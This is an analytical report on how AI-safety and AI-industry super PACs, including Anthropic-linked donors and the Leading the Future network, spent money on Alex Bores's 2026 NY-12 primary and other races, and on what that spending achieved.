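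In April, *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*, an article in Transformer, revealed that Anthropic had barred Public First Action from using its gift to influence federal elections, contrary to earlier reports. Anthropic disclosed this only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected the earlier reports. Transformer thought the mistake had helped both, because politicians who expected a rich company to defend them had less reason to fear Leading the Future. In July, Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and said that neither gift could be used to influence an election for federal, state or local office.

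Many people missed the correction. A week before the primary, Fortune's *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (2026) reported that Anthropic itself had spent $10 million to rescue Bores. On election night, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take cues from either.

The restriction kept Anthropic's money out of election advertising, but the money could still help indirectly by paying for the nonprofit's staff, polling and issue campaigns, which would free other donors' gifts for elections. Anthropic's money also gave the nonprofit more room to campaign under tax law. A 501(c)(4) may not make campaigning its primary activity, which is usually read to mean that campaigning must stay below half of its spending. Public First Action gave its super PACs about $24 million by the end of September 2026, so on that reading it would have needed to spend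 more than $24 million on other work, all of which Anthropic's $40 million could have covered.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, which could spend it on elections. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported the gift in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* on 16 July, more than three weeks after the primary. The super PAC raised about $3.4 million that quarter and passed $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Some of Amodei's money therefore probably helped pay for Bores's advertising. Anthropic, like OpenAI, stayed out of the campaign as a company while one of its leaders gave personally, although the Brockmans gave 25 times as much as Amodei.

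### The other donors

Transformer's records of FEC filings up to 30 September 2026 name seven people who gave the network's super PACs at least $250,000 each. Five of them worked at Anthropic.

| Donor | Employer | Total to the three super PACs |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Lofgren | Anthropic | $1,004,900 |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | $1,000,000 |
| Jan Leike | Anthropic | $600,000 |
| Michael Cohen | University of California | $500,000 |
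| Shauna Kravec | Anthropic | $500,000 |
| Nicholas Joseph | Anthropic | $250,000 |
| Kate Woolverton | Google DeepMind | $250,000 |

Named individuals gave the super PACs about $4.3 million in all. The nonprofit gave about $24 million, roughly four-fifths of their money, and does not disclose its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* described the people who had given directly by April as connected to effective altruism and the Bay Area's AI safety community. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, whom critics accuse of bankrolling the whole movement, are not among the super PACs' leading donors, though they may have given to the nonprofit.

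Public First Action said it had raised $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then. If the group's figures are accurate, at least $55 million came from donors whom the public cannot identify.

Transformer's April warning that the network might be a "paper tiger" was mistaken, though it was reasonable when the three super PACs had disclosed only $3.48 million in spending. In July, Axios still said safety groups were far behind the industry in fundraising. That was true of the cash in their super PACs, but nobody outside Public First Action could see how much the nonprofit held.

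### How much it spent on Bores

Published figures for spending in support of Bores range from about $13 million to more than $19 million. The figures cover different groups, and even those for the same group differ.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About $13.2 million | The Public First network's share of the $21.3 million that Sledge found both networks had spent on Bores |
| $15 million | The Public First network, as Bloomberg reported after the election |
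| $15.03 million | Jobs and Democracy, in Transformer's records up to 1 December 2026 |
| $19.4 million | Jobs and Democracy, Dream NYC and You Can Push Back together, on the day of the primary |

*Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the highest figure, which includes two groups outside the Public First network. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, created one of them, You Can Push Back, which had spent $1.9 million by early June. The other, Dream NYC, received at least $790,000 from Anthropic employees, apparently all from Daniel Ziegler.

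The gap between $13.2 million and $15 million is harder to explain, because both Sledge and Transformer used FEC records. Super PACs report large purchases within a day or two, then report them again in regular statements, and often amend both. Two careful counts can reach different totals depending on how they treat late or amended reports. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg reprint, matches Transformer's figure, but Bloomberg relied on Public First's own numbers for at least some of its totals. A range of $13 million to $15 million is safer than either figure.

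In a filing of 10 June, Jobs and Democracy reported spending $3.9 million on the race up to 5 June, so on any count at least two-thirds of the total came in the last 18 days. Nearly $10 million of the committee's income that quarter came from the nonprofit, which means that anonymous donors paid for most of that late spending.

Traceable donations from Anthropic's employees could have covered only about a fifth of the $19.4 million. According to Transformer's *Anthropic*, employees gave the Public First super PACs and Dream NYC about $4 million that might have been used for Bores. They gave another $263,000 directly to his campaign. Some may also have given to the nonprofit, but no public record would show it.

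Support for Bores made up about four-fifths of what Jobs and Democracy spent for or against candidates in the 2026 election. The network told Bloomberg that it had put more than $63 million into the midterms, while its super PACs reported about $26 million to the FEC. The nonprofit's own advertising may account for part of the difference. The FEC lists the nonprofit as a sponsor of "electioneering communications", which are broadcast advertisements that name a candidate shortly before an election but don't necessarily tell people how to vote.

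### The advertisements

Less is known about Jobs and Democracy's messages to Manhattan voters than about Think Big's. The 10 June filing lists $212,520 for television and $209,269 for digital advertising, with no description of either. Winsome Marketing's blog, a weak source, reports that the network answered the ICE attack by blaming "right-wing billionaires" trying to buy a congressional seat. The blog adds that the advertisement, like Think Big's, did not mention the fight over AI regulation.

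The description of the donors was partly fair. Brockman and Andreessen had given heavily to Trump, although their network also supported Democrats. Public First, like its rival, supported candidates from both parties. In Utah it backed a Republican, Celeste Maloy, and an advertisement quoted by the Los Angeles Times promoted her mainly by citing Trump's praise. In North Carolina, Jobs and Democracy presented Representative Valerie Foushee as a fighter against Trump and ICE, again without mentioning AI.

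The nonprofit's own advertisements were more likely to discuss AI. One said that New Jersey needed leaders like the Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked viewers to urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". The nonprofit had a legal reason to talk about AI, because an advertisement about a policy can count as public education. A super PAC could choose whichever subject won the most votes, and both networks evidently concluded that in a Democratic primary this was usually Trump or ICE.

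Nguyen describes a Politico investigation that found at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts posting in support of Bores, and evidence suggesting a connection to You Can Push Back, an allied group. The group declined to comment. If it ran the accounts, Bores's side also used messages that hid their source, though no published report describes the accounts posting violent content like that of "Jonathan Doomer".

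### Whether Anthropic profits from the rules

Critics suspect that Anthropic supports policies because they would help its business, according to the tracker Citation Needed. Molly White, who runs the tracker, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". The two companies compete for customers, staff and investors.

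The usual version of the charge, that regulation protects large companies from small ones, does not fit the RAISE Act well. Anthropic replies that transparency rules should cover only the most powerful models and that good rules mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less".

A better version of the argument is that the rules would burden Anthropic less than its competitors. A company that already tests its models carefully and publishes the results loses little when the law requires everyone to do so, and a reputation for caution may attract customers when the public is thinking about danger. The rules would also protect it from competitors who would cut corners. Voluntary caution puts a company at a disadvantage when its rivals do not share it, and *AI Is the New AIPAC* (Andrabi, 2026) points out that Anthropic had by then dropped a safety commitment it once said set it apart from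 OpenAI.

Parts of Anthropic's July programme would directly help its business. The company asked for action against "distillation attacks", in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers, and for tighter controls on chip exports, which would slow its Chinese rivals. Both measures would also benefit OpenAI.

Other parts could hurt Anthropic's business. The company asked for civil penalties, independent evaluation, and government power to slow or block the release of a model that posed a serious risk of catastrophe. That last power resembles the deployment ban that New York dropped from the RAISE Act. A company seeking only an advantage over its rivals would be unlikely to start by asking the government to block its own products. It might still do so if it expected to pass a government safety test more easily than they would, or if it thought Congress was unlikely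 to create one.

Gifts from employees of Anthropic's competitors also weaken the view that the network serves purely commercial interests. Woolverton gave $250,000 while working at Google DeepMind, and Dillon Bowen, an OpenAI employee, gave $5,000. But most of the money from named donors came from Anthropic's staff, many of whom probably own shares in the company.

### The criticism from the left

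Andrabi is communications director of Justice Democrats, which helps left-wing candidates challenge other Democrats in primaries. He argues that the two AI networks are the same, and compares both to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC and the cryptocurrency industry. He says each company claims to be the good one while its super PACs hide behind vague names and ads on unrelated issues.

Andrabi's main example is Foushee's primary. Jobs and Democracy spent more than $1.6 million supporting her in the final week, after party leaders had appointed her to a commission drafting AI rules. Her opponent, Nida Allam, wanted a federal ban on new AI data centres, and Foushee did not. Andrabi's group supported Allam, so he had a stake in the race, but the facts support part of his complaint. The network had promised to defend politicians who wanted stricter rules, yet it spent heavily to help Foushee beat a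 candidate who wanted a stricter rule on data centres than she did. Public First's programme concerned catastrophic risk, transparency and chips, while the left was more worried about electricity bills, jobs and war.

In March, Andrabi called Jobs and Democracy "Anthropic's super PAC". The restriction that Transformer revealed in April shows that this was wrong, but it makes the complaint about secrecy more serious, because voters would at least have known who paid for the advertising if Anthropic had. Transformer found it ironic that a group with transparency as its first policy aim had passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to super PACs. This criticism is somewhat more credible because Transformer's main funder supports AI safety work.

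In the network's defense, Cohen told Transformer that routing money through a nonprofit "seems pretty standard", which is true but only shows that others do it too. Transformer acknowledged that hiding a dangerous AI model's flaws could do far more harm than hiding a donor's name. Carson argued that every dollar the network raised showed politicians that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". That is a good reason to raise money, but it does not explain why the donors had to be anonymous. Public First Action declined to discuss them.

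### Interests on both sides

OpenAI and Anthropic face the same duties under the RAISE Act, yet their leaders funded opposite sides, so compliance costs alone cannot explain the choice. Anthropic's position might reflect commercial strategy, since it markets itself as the careful company. It might also reflect belief, since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after disagreeing about safety, years before either company had a super PAC to support. If belief explains part of Anthropic's position, it is harder to rule out as a motive for Andreessen or Brockman.

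Self-interest can still explain the attacks on Bores, because his attackers were investors and an executive with large stakes in AI, whatever his defenders stood to gain. But this explanation can no longer rely on a contrast between a self-interested industry and disinterested advocates.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thinks Anthropic started the fight. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports his argument that Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws, and that the fight might not have happened without that support. Anthropic supported such laws before August 2025, but Meta's large spending on state politics suggests that other companies would have fought them anyway.

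### Whether the money made the charge true

Opponents called Bores the candidate of a wealthy movement before Public First had spent anything on him. Think Big ran its Bankman-Fried advertisement two months before the network first supported him. The charge that Anthropic had bought him became prominent in May and June, when the outside spending made it much easier to believe.

Leading the Future had helped to attract some of the spending that it then presented as proof that Bores was for sale. Cohen said that its super PAC had motivated his $500,000 gift, and Public First Action attributed its June fundraising to anger at the attacks on candidates who favoured regulation.

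The donors' wish to counter Leading the Future explains their early spending better than their late spending. On 4 June, spending was fairly close, at $5.5 million for Bores and $4.17 million against him, according to Transformer. By the day of the primary, his supporters had added about $14 million and his opponents about $4 million. Donors who only wanted to counter Leading the Future could have stopped much earlier. Kovacevich thought the network wanted to claim credit for electing a champion of AI regulation.

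Bores could not legally direct any of this spending. His campaign had not planned to make AI safety central to the race, and it avoided talking about the super PACs that were doing so on his behalf. That left Vlasto and the rival candidates to interpret the spending for voters.

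## Why Bores lost, and what the result can show

Bores lost to Lasher by 4,303 votes out of nearly 108,000. The margin is so small that the attacks on Bores, Lasher's endorsements, and the $10 million that a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent supporting him could each have decided the race.

### The count and the money

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 41,940 | 38.9% |
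| Alex Bores | 37,637 | 34.9% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 11,719 | 10.9% |
| Nina Schwalbe | 7,819 | 7.2% |
| George Conway | 6,588 | 6.1% |
| Others and write-ins | 2,187 | 2.0% |

Early counts had put Lasher at 39.1 per cent and Bores at 35.0, so the late ballots changed little. Turnout was high by local standards. About 73,400 people voted the same night in the neighbouring 13th district, where a challenger narrowly unseated a five-term congressman.

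Most press accounts put the cost of the race at $27 million, roughly what the AI groups and their allies spent. That figure excludes the money from Bloomberg's side, which was $10 million according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. The figures for two of the smaller groups come from Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. *Ai super pacs alex bores new york 12th district*, a copy of an article from The Verge, also reports a late pledge from the Guardrails Alliance, a new group made up mainly of unions and technology workers.

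| Group | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Think Big (Leading the Future network) | Against Bores | $8.2 million |
| Jobs and Democracy (Public First network) | For Bores | $13 million to $15 million |
| You Can Push Back (Chris Larsen) | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| Dream NYC (AI workers and others) | For Bores | $2.5 million |
| Guardrails Alliance | For Bores | $250,000 pledged |
| Super PAC backed by Bloomberg | For Lasher | $10 million |

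Bores therefore had at least $19 million of outside help. Lasher had $10 million and also stood to gain from the $8 million that Think Big spent attacking Bores, his main rival. If that spending is counted, the two had nearly equal help. Money also did not guarantee votes. Conway finished fifth, although his own campaign had spent $5.7 million by 3 June, more than the Bores and Lasher campaigns combined.

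### Bores in the polls

Nobody appears to have published a poll of the race before November 2025, when Leading the Future named Bores as its target. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI says in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores was in single digits until the network got involved. Calvin may have seen private polling, and single digits would be a normal starting point for an Assembly member whom few people knew outside his part of the district.

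| Dates, 2026 | Pollster | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–9 February | Schoen Cooperman | 9% | 8% | 23% | 33% |
| 22–25 February | Schoen Cooperman | 11% | 6% | 23% | 36% |
| 26–27 February | Public Policy Polling | 20% | 19% | 18% | 30% |
| 25 February–2 March | GQR | 11% | 11% | 25% | 33% |
| 9–13 March | Hart Research | 19% | 14% | 22% | 28% |
| 16–22 April | Honan Strategy Group | 19% | 28% | 20% | 23% |
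| 6–9 May | Hart Research | 21% | 20% | 17% | 28% |
| 11–15 May | Tavern Research | 20% | 16% | 17% | 28% |
| 12–14 May | GQR | 26% | 23% | 14% | 20%, with minor candidates |
| 16–17 May | Emerson College | 20% | 22% | 11% | 32% |
| 23 June | Result | 34.9% | 38.9% | 10.9% | |

Comparing polls from different firms can suggest a surge that didn't happen. In one week around the end of February, two polls put Bores at 11 per cent and a third put him at 20. *2 Front Runners Emerge In Race To Represent UES In Congress* attributes the third poll to Dream NYC, which was supporting him. City & State (2026) reported in March that Conway's campaign had commissioned one of the other two.

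Repeated polls by the same firm are a safer guide. Bores gained two points in Schoen Cooperman's polls during February and two in Hart's between March and May, both well within the margin of error. He had gained 15 points in GQR's polls by mid-May, but Lasher had gained 12 in the same polls.

Between the first poll in February and the final count, Bores gained 26 points and Lasher gained 31. No national super PAC attacked Lasher, so Bores's gain is poor evidence that the attacks on him helped his campaign. Much of his gain probably came from undecided voters making up their minds and from Schlossberg, the early leader, losing support.

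Betting odds moved in a similar way. Transformer reported that Bores's chance of winning on Kalshi, a betting market, rose from 10 per cent when the network entered the race to 31 per cent the day before the vote, while Lasher's rose from 61 to 68 per cent. Lasher was the favourite on both dates, and by the second, bettors gave the other candidates almost no chance.

The last published poll covered only likely voters aged 50 and over. Siena College ran it for AARP, an organisation for older Americans, and found Lasher ahead by 32 per cent to 21, with about a fifth undecided. In the election, Bores did best in younger neighbourhoods such as Kips Bay and Hudson Yards. Lasher won the Upper West Side comfortably and did better than expected on the Upper East Side, which Bores needed because his Assembly district was there.

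### Three accounts of the result

Few people have argued outright that the attacks caused Bores's loss. NOTUS comes closest, counting the result among Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. The polls provide some support for this view. Bores led by an average of 1.5 points in the four May polls, then lost by four points after Think Big spent about half of its money in June. But his supporters spent more than three times as much as Think Big in those same weeks. Averages of small polls are also unreliable, and more than a quarter of voters in the May polls were undecided or nearly so.

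The network did not claim credit for the defeat. Vlasto's statement after the vote listed its policy aims and did not celebrate. Calvin told Axios that this was remarkable and that he thought the network knew it was "not responsible" for the result. The network may equally have seen no advantage in boasting about a race whose winner had just disowned both AI companies.

Calvin, by contrast, thinks the backlash against the attacks "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Piper (2026) argued much the same in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*. She thinks Fairshake's methods worked for cryptocurrency because most voters ignore the subject, but fail for AI because voters are starting to care about it intensely. The Verge (2026), in *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, called the outcome a draw and wrote that Bores's popularity had surged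 after the network targeted him. Calvin's organisation campaigns for AI safety laws, so he has an interest in persuading politicians that the industry's money is harmless, and Piper declared the strategy a failure the day before the vote, without knowing the result.

A March poll provides some evidence for their account. Hart Research's *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026) had Bores at 19 per cent among all voters but at 38 per cent among those familiar with all four main candidates, well ahead of Lasher's 24. Schlossberg, whose name everyone knew, fell from 22 per cent to 16 in the same group. If people tended to support Bores once they had heard of him, even hostile publicity might have helped him. However, voters who were familiar with all four candidates in March probably followed politics more closely than most, and they could have learned about Bores from friendly news coverage or from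 living in his Assembly district.

The third account is that Lasher won because the party's leading figures in the district wanted him to. West Side Spirit's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I. is “the Fight of Our Time”* (2026) stresses his backing from Nadler, Hochul and Bloomberg. Transformer wrote that the odds were always in his favour, and Rogelberg reported that he had been expected to win. He had been Hochul's director of policy, and she and Nadler came to his victory party, according to Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race*. The contest also repeated one from 2022, when redistricting had merged an east side seat with a west side seat and Nadler, from the west, beat Carolyn Maloney, from the east. Maloney endorsed Bores in the race against Lasher.

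Endorsements probably counted for more than usual because the candidates agreed on so much. When a New Yorker reporter asked Bores to name a policy on which he and Lasher differed, he could not. But Nadler's endorsement had no visible effect at first. Nadler endorsed Lasher on 9 February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* (2026), the day Schoen Cooperman finished its first poll. In its second poll, two weeks later, Lasher's support was 6 per cent, down from 8. Each poll had 300 respondents, so the polls could have missed a modest gain. Most voters may also not have heard of the endorsement until it was advertised, and the Bloomberg-backed super PAC could afford plenty of advertising.

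Many people may have voted on issues other than AI. Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) describes the candidates' views on Israel as a key focus of the campaign, and the older voters in the AARP poll were most concerned about Social Security and the cost of living.

The first two accounts can both be true. Think Big's advertisements may have turned some viewers against Bores, but without Leading the Future he would have had much less national press coverage and probably less outside money. The network's campaign could therefore have gained him votes overall, even if the advertisements lost him some.

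One race is not enough to separate these effects, because nobody can observe the same primary without the attacks. Comparing similar races would help, but Bores was the only candidate the network had opposed. Outside groups often get credit for defeats that would have happened anyway. In 2024 a super PAC affiliated with the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC spent more than $14 million against Jamaal Bowman, a New York congressman. The Forward's *AIPAC spent more than $14M to unseat Jamaal Bowman* says that earlier polls already showed him losing. Piper counts the same race among the successes of Fairshake, which spent $2 million on it.

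Outside groups also lose often in New York. Citizens Union's *How Big Money Lost and Small Donors Won* (2025) found that super PACs' preferred candidates lost eight major contests in the city's 2025 primaries and won four. The comparison is rough because city candidates can get public matching funds and candidates for Congress cannot. A defeat also does not mean that the advertising had no effect, since the candidate might have done worse without it.

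### How many votes the attacks could have moved

The attacks could have decided the race by persuading a small share of voters. Suppose that they moved a share *s* of all voters away from Bores, and that a fraction *f* of these people voted for Lasher. Each switch to Lasher changed the margin between the two by two votes, and each switch to another candidate changed it by one. Bores therefore lost the nomination because of the attacks if *s* × (1 + *f*) was greater than 4.0 per cent.

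| Where the lost voters went | Voters needed to change the result | Share of all voters |
|---|---|---|
| All to Lasher | 2,152 | 2.0% |
| Split like the rest of the field, with 60% going to Lasher | About 2,700 | 2.5% |
| All to other candidates | 4,304 | 4.0% |

In the middle case, which is the most realistic, Think Big would have had to turn about 2,700 voters away from Bores. That is one in 40 of everyone who voted in the primary, or about one in 15 of those who would otherwise have supported him. Its $8.16 million comes to about $76 per primary voter, or about $3,000 for each of the 2,700 votes.

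Research on political advertising suggests that an effect of this size is possible, though larger than a campaign should count on. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments, with 34,000 people in total, that tested advertisements from the 2016 presidential race. On average, seeing an advertisement changed people's choice of candidate by less than one percentage point, and the effects were about as small during the primaries as in the general election. The attacks on Bores could have had a larger effect because few Manhattan Democrats had a firm opinion of him, whereas viewers in the experiments already had firm opinions of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. Many Manhattan Democrats must also have seen the attacks repeatedly.

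Other studies find more room for persuasion in races like this one. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact had no average effect on whom people voted for in general elections. It found more sign of persuasion in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot follow a party label. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) found that television advertising has much larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential races.

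The timing of the advertising also matters. *How Large and Long-lived Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel, Green and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in Texas that randomly varied when and how heavily the governor's campaign advertised in different parts of the state. Heavy advertising raised his support by several points, but the gain faded quickly. Any effect the ICE advertisement had on support for Bores in January had probably worn off by June. The effect of the roughly $4 million that Think Big spent in the last three weeks had much less time to fade.

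Together, these studies suggest that the attack advertisements could plausibly have lost Bores between zero and four points, a range that includes the 2.5 points that would have changed the result. The same research applies to the advertisements supporting him. If both kinds moved the same number of voters per dollar, the $19 million spent supporting him gained him more votes than the $8 million spent attacking him lost. But the supporting money may have moved fewer voters per dollar, because most of it arrived in the last few weeks, when voters had already seen many advertisements and each extra one probably had less effect.

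Attacks can also make a candidate better known. *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, 2007), a review of the research, concluded that negative campaigning does not reliably win votes, but that people remember it and learn about the campaign from it. The claim that the attacks backfired is therefore believable if it refers to everything that followed from the network's decision to target Bores, including the money and the news coverage. But there is no good evidence that the advertisements themselves made people like him.

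### Why the network left Lasher alone

Axios noted that Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act, but Leading the Future did not attack him. He also supports a national moratorium on building data centres, which would cost AI companies far more than New York's reporting rules. According to Rogelberg, Lasher promised after his victory to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores.

Bores did go further in some respects. Transformer lists his proposals for compulsory independent testing of frontier models and a possible "kill switch" for AI development. In April 2026 he also proposed a tax on AI use and on shares in frontier companies, to compensate workers who lose their jobs. The tax proposal cannot explain the attacks, because the network had chosen him as a target five months earlier.

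The interest explanation works better if the donors wanted to warn other politicians than if they simply wanted a friendlier member of Congress from the 12th district. Spending $8 million to help Lasher beat Bores was a poor use of their money if they only wanted the seat. Kovacevich, of Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly "about sending a signal to other politicians". He took the signal to be that anyone who leads a push for AI rules without the industry's input becomes a target. One prominent example is enough to send that signal, and the bill's author is the obvious choice. Attacking every co-sponsor would have been expensive and would have made the warning less clear, because legislators often add their names to popular bills. Bores said in his concession speech that powerful people had "wanted to make me an example". Donors who sincerely believed that state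 AI laws were harmful would have had the same reason to single him out.

Lasher was also a less attractive target for practical reasons. He was the favourite, and he had the support of the governor, whom the industry would have to deal with again. Attacking both him and Bores might have helped Schlossberg or Conway win, and their views on AI were less well known.

Under the credibility explanation, the difference comes from the candidates' donors. Lasher had no ties to effective altruists comparable to Bores's, so distrust of the movement would have given the network no reason to attack him.

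Comparing Bores with Lasher cannot show which explanation is right, because they differ on both points. Separating the explanations would require candidates who differed from Bores on only one point or the other, and this primary had none.

| | Close ties to effective altruist donors | Few such ties |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a major AI law | Bores: attacked | An attack would favour the interest explanation |
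| Supported AI rules without leading on them | An attack would favour the credibility explanation | Lasher: not attacked |

The Public First network, some of whose donors had ties to effective altruism, also supported candidates who had not written major AI laws, such as Foushee and Maloy, and Leading the Future did not attack them. This slightly favours the interest explanation. However, support from an outside group is a weaker tie than the direct donations Bores received and his friendships, and much of that support came after Leading the Future had picked its first target.

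The network's internal discussions from autumn 2025 would be far better evidence. If its organisers listed the legislators who had sponsored AI bills and picked the one running for Congress, Bores's donors were incidental. If they started from a list of politicians with effective altruist supporters, or passed over another bill's author because he had no such supporters, the credibility explanation deserves much more weight.

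## Results in the other 2026 races

Bloomberg's count just after the general election, reprinted by NDTV Profit, showed that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future supported had won, compared with 10 of 17 for the Public First network. Two of the 48 races were still undecided, including Republican Cindy Hyde-Smith's close Senate race in Mississippi, so Leading the Future's final total is between 41 and 43 wins, or 85 to 90 per cent. These rates are poor evidence of either network's influence, because many of the candidates would have won anyway.

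### Front-runners and safe seats

Leading the Future often supported favourites. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* lists Julia Letlow, who was expected to win both the runoff and the general election for a Senate seat in Louisiana, and Kevin Hern, the front-runner for a Senate seat in Oklahoma. Public First's Republican committee also spent about $808,000 supporting Hern, according to Citation Needed.

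A high win rate can be weak evidence that the network's spending affected the results. If 40 of the 48 candidates each had a 97 per cent chance of winning whatever the network did, and the other eight had an even chance, the expected number of winners without any spending would be 40 × 0.97 + 8 × 0.5, or about 43. These probabilities are invented, but a record of 41 to 43 wins could easily occur even if the money had no effect.

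Primaries are a better test because they decide the winner in most safe seats. An article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office found in July 2026 that 25 of the network's 28 candidates had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had not yet had theirs. The candidate who lost was Jesse Jackson Jr. of Illinois, on whom the network spent $1.4 million, more than on any other House candidate it supported, according to Citation Needed. The network spent more than that on only one candidate, Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost in November. A super PAC may spend most on candidates who are already in trouble, so these losses do not show that the money was useless.

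The Associated Press reported that the AI and cryptocurrency industries "spent big and lost often" in the Illinois primaries (Fortune, 2026). Leading the Future backed Jackson, who lost, but Fox News reported that it also spent more than $1 million to help Melissa Bean defeat several candidates to her left.

Chris Gober, the Texas Republican whom the network supported when it first attacked Bores, won his primary on 3 March. The Los Angeles Times called the race "hotly contested" and described Gober as an ally of Trump. He had also worked as a lawyer for Elon Musk, and these connections may have helped him as much as the advertising did. Since the network's advertisement for him did not mention AI, his victory does not show that Texas Republicans wanted lighter AI rules. Craig Murphy, a Republican consultant in Texas, told the newspaper that the group was "trying to be helpful in a campaign".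 A candidate may remember such help once in office, even if his voters never learn the donors' reasons for it.

### The general election

Both networks largely withdrew after the primaries. Sledge's analysis for The Intercept found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by 26 October. According to the newsletter HR NEWS (2026), Public First had spent $1.1 million on the general election and Leading the Future $7.4 million, of which about 31 per cent, or $2.3 million, went to races that the election-analysis site FiftyPlusOne rated competitive. The final share for the two networks was probably closer to 10 per cent, because Leading the Future continued to spend on Graham until the vote.

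Sledge concluded that the industry cut back once it saw how voters felt about data centres and AI. Leading the Future instead said that primaries were a more effective place to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarises a TechCrunch article. The group had followed that strategy from the start, but with $34 million in hand it could have spent more on both primaries and general elections. Public hostility may well have influenced its decision to cut back.

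Graham was the main exception. Trump had won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024, but her seat was already in danger when Building the Future, the network's data-centre committee, joined the race in the final weeks. Published totals for the network's spending on her range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million. She received 46.5 per cent of the vote and lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who wanted more protection for children online.

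Carson, of Public First, said Graham's defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). But Republicans lost across the country that night, including in Texas, so Graham might have lost whatever her position on data centres.

Leading the Future's record was much worse in the contested general elections for which results are available:

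| Candidate | Race | Network's reported spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham (Republican) | South Carolina, Senate | $5.2 million | Lost |
| Aaron Flint (Republican) | Montana, 1st district | At least $500,000, including Buckhout | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | North Carolina, 1st district | Included in Flint's figure | Lost |
| Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Florida, 25th district | Over $300,000, in the primaries | Won |

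One win in four competitive races is a much lower rate than 41 in 48, though a win for Hyde-Smith would make it two in five. The Daily Caller News Foundation, citing Wired, also reported that most of the network's candidates in competitive races had lost. The lower rate may be too harsh a measure, because a seat can look competitive in hindsight only because the favourite lost. Fox News had described Flint's district as reliably Republican when the network first supported him. Four races are also too few to show whether the losses came from bad judgement or a bad year for Republicans.

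Public First's overall rate, 59 per cent, needs the same caution. Several of its losing candidates were Republicans, and UA.News found that Public First did better with Democrats. In Florida's 25th district, the group spent about $857,000 supporting Scott Singer and $740,000 against a rival Republican, Daniel Franzese. Singer became the nominee but lost to Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future had supported in the primaries. Both networks had done most of their spending there before Singer and Moskowitz faced each other, so the result was less of a direct defeat for Public First than it appears.

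### Candidates who took the help and disagreed

The network's winning candidates did not always support its policy. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, a Republican who won the race for governor of Florida. NDTV Profit reported that he ultimately supported state AI rules that the network's funders opposed. By August, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026), he had announced a federal bill to regulate data centres and signalled support for an "AI bill of rights" that the Florida legislature had failed to pass. Public First was also running advertisements for him, citing his apparent opposition to federal preemption. Both sides could claim his victory, but as governor he will be able to sign the kind of state law that Leading the Future wanted Congress to override.

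Val Hoyle, a Democratic congresswoman from Oregon, had stated her position before the network endorsed her, whereas Donalds may have changed his afterwards. In 2025 she called the White House's attempt to preempt state AI laws "outrageous". Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future — then backtracked* reports that the network endorsed her after she filled in a questionnaire from Build American AI. The network spent about $292,000 on advertisements for her. In her first statement, she stressed that AI "must be regulated". After Transformer contacted the network for comment, she revised the statement several times and ended by saying that Democrats could not ignore the industry.

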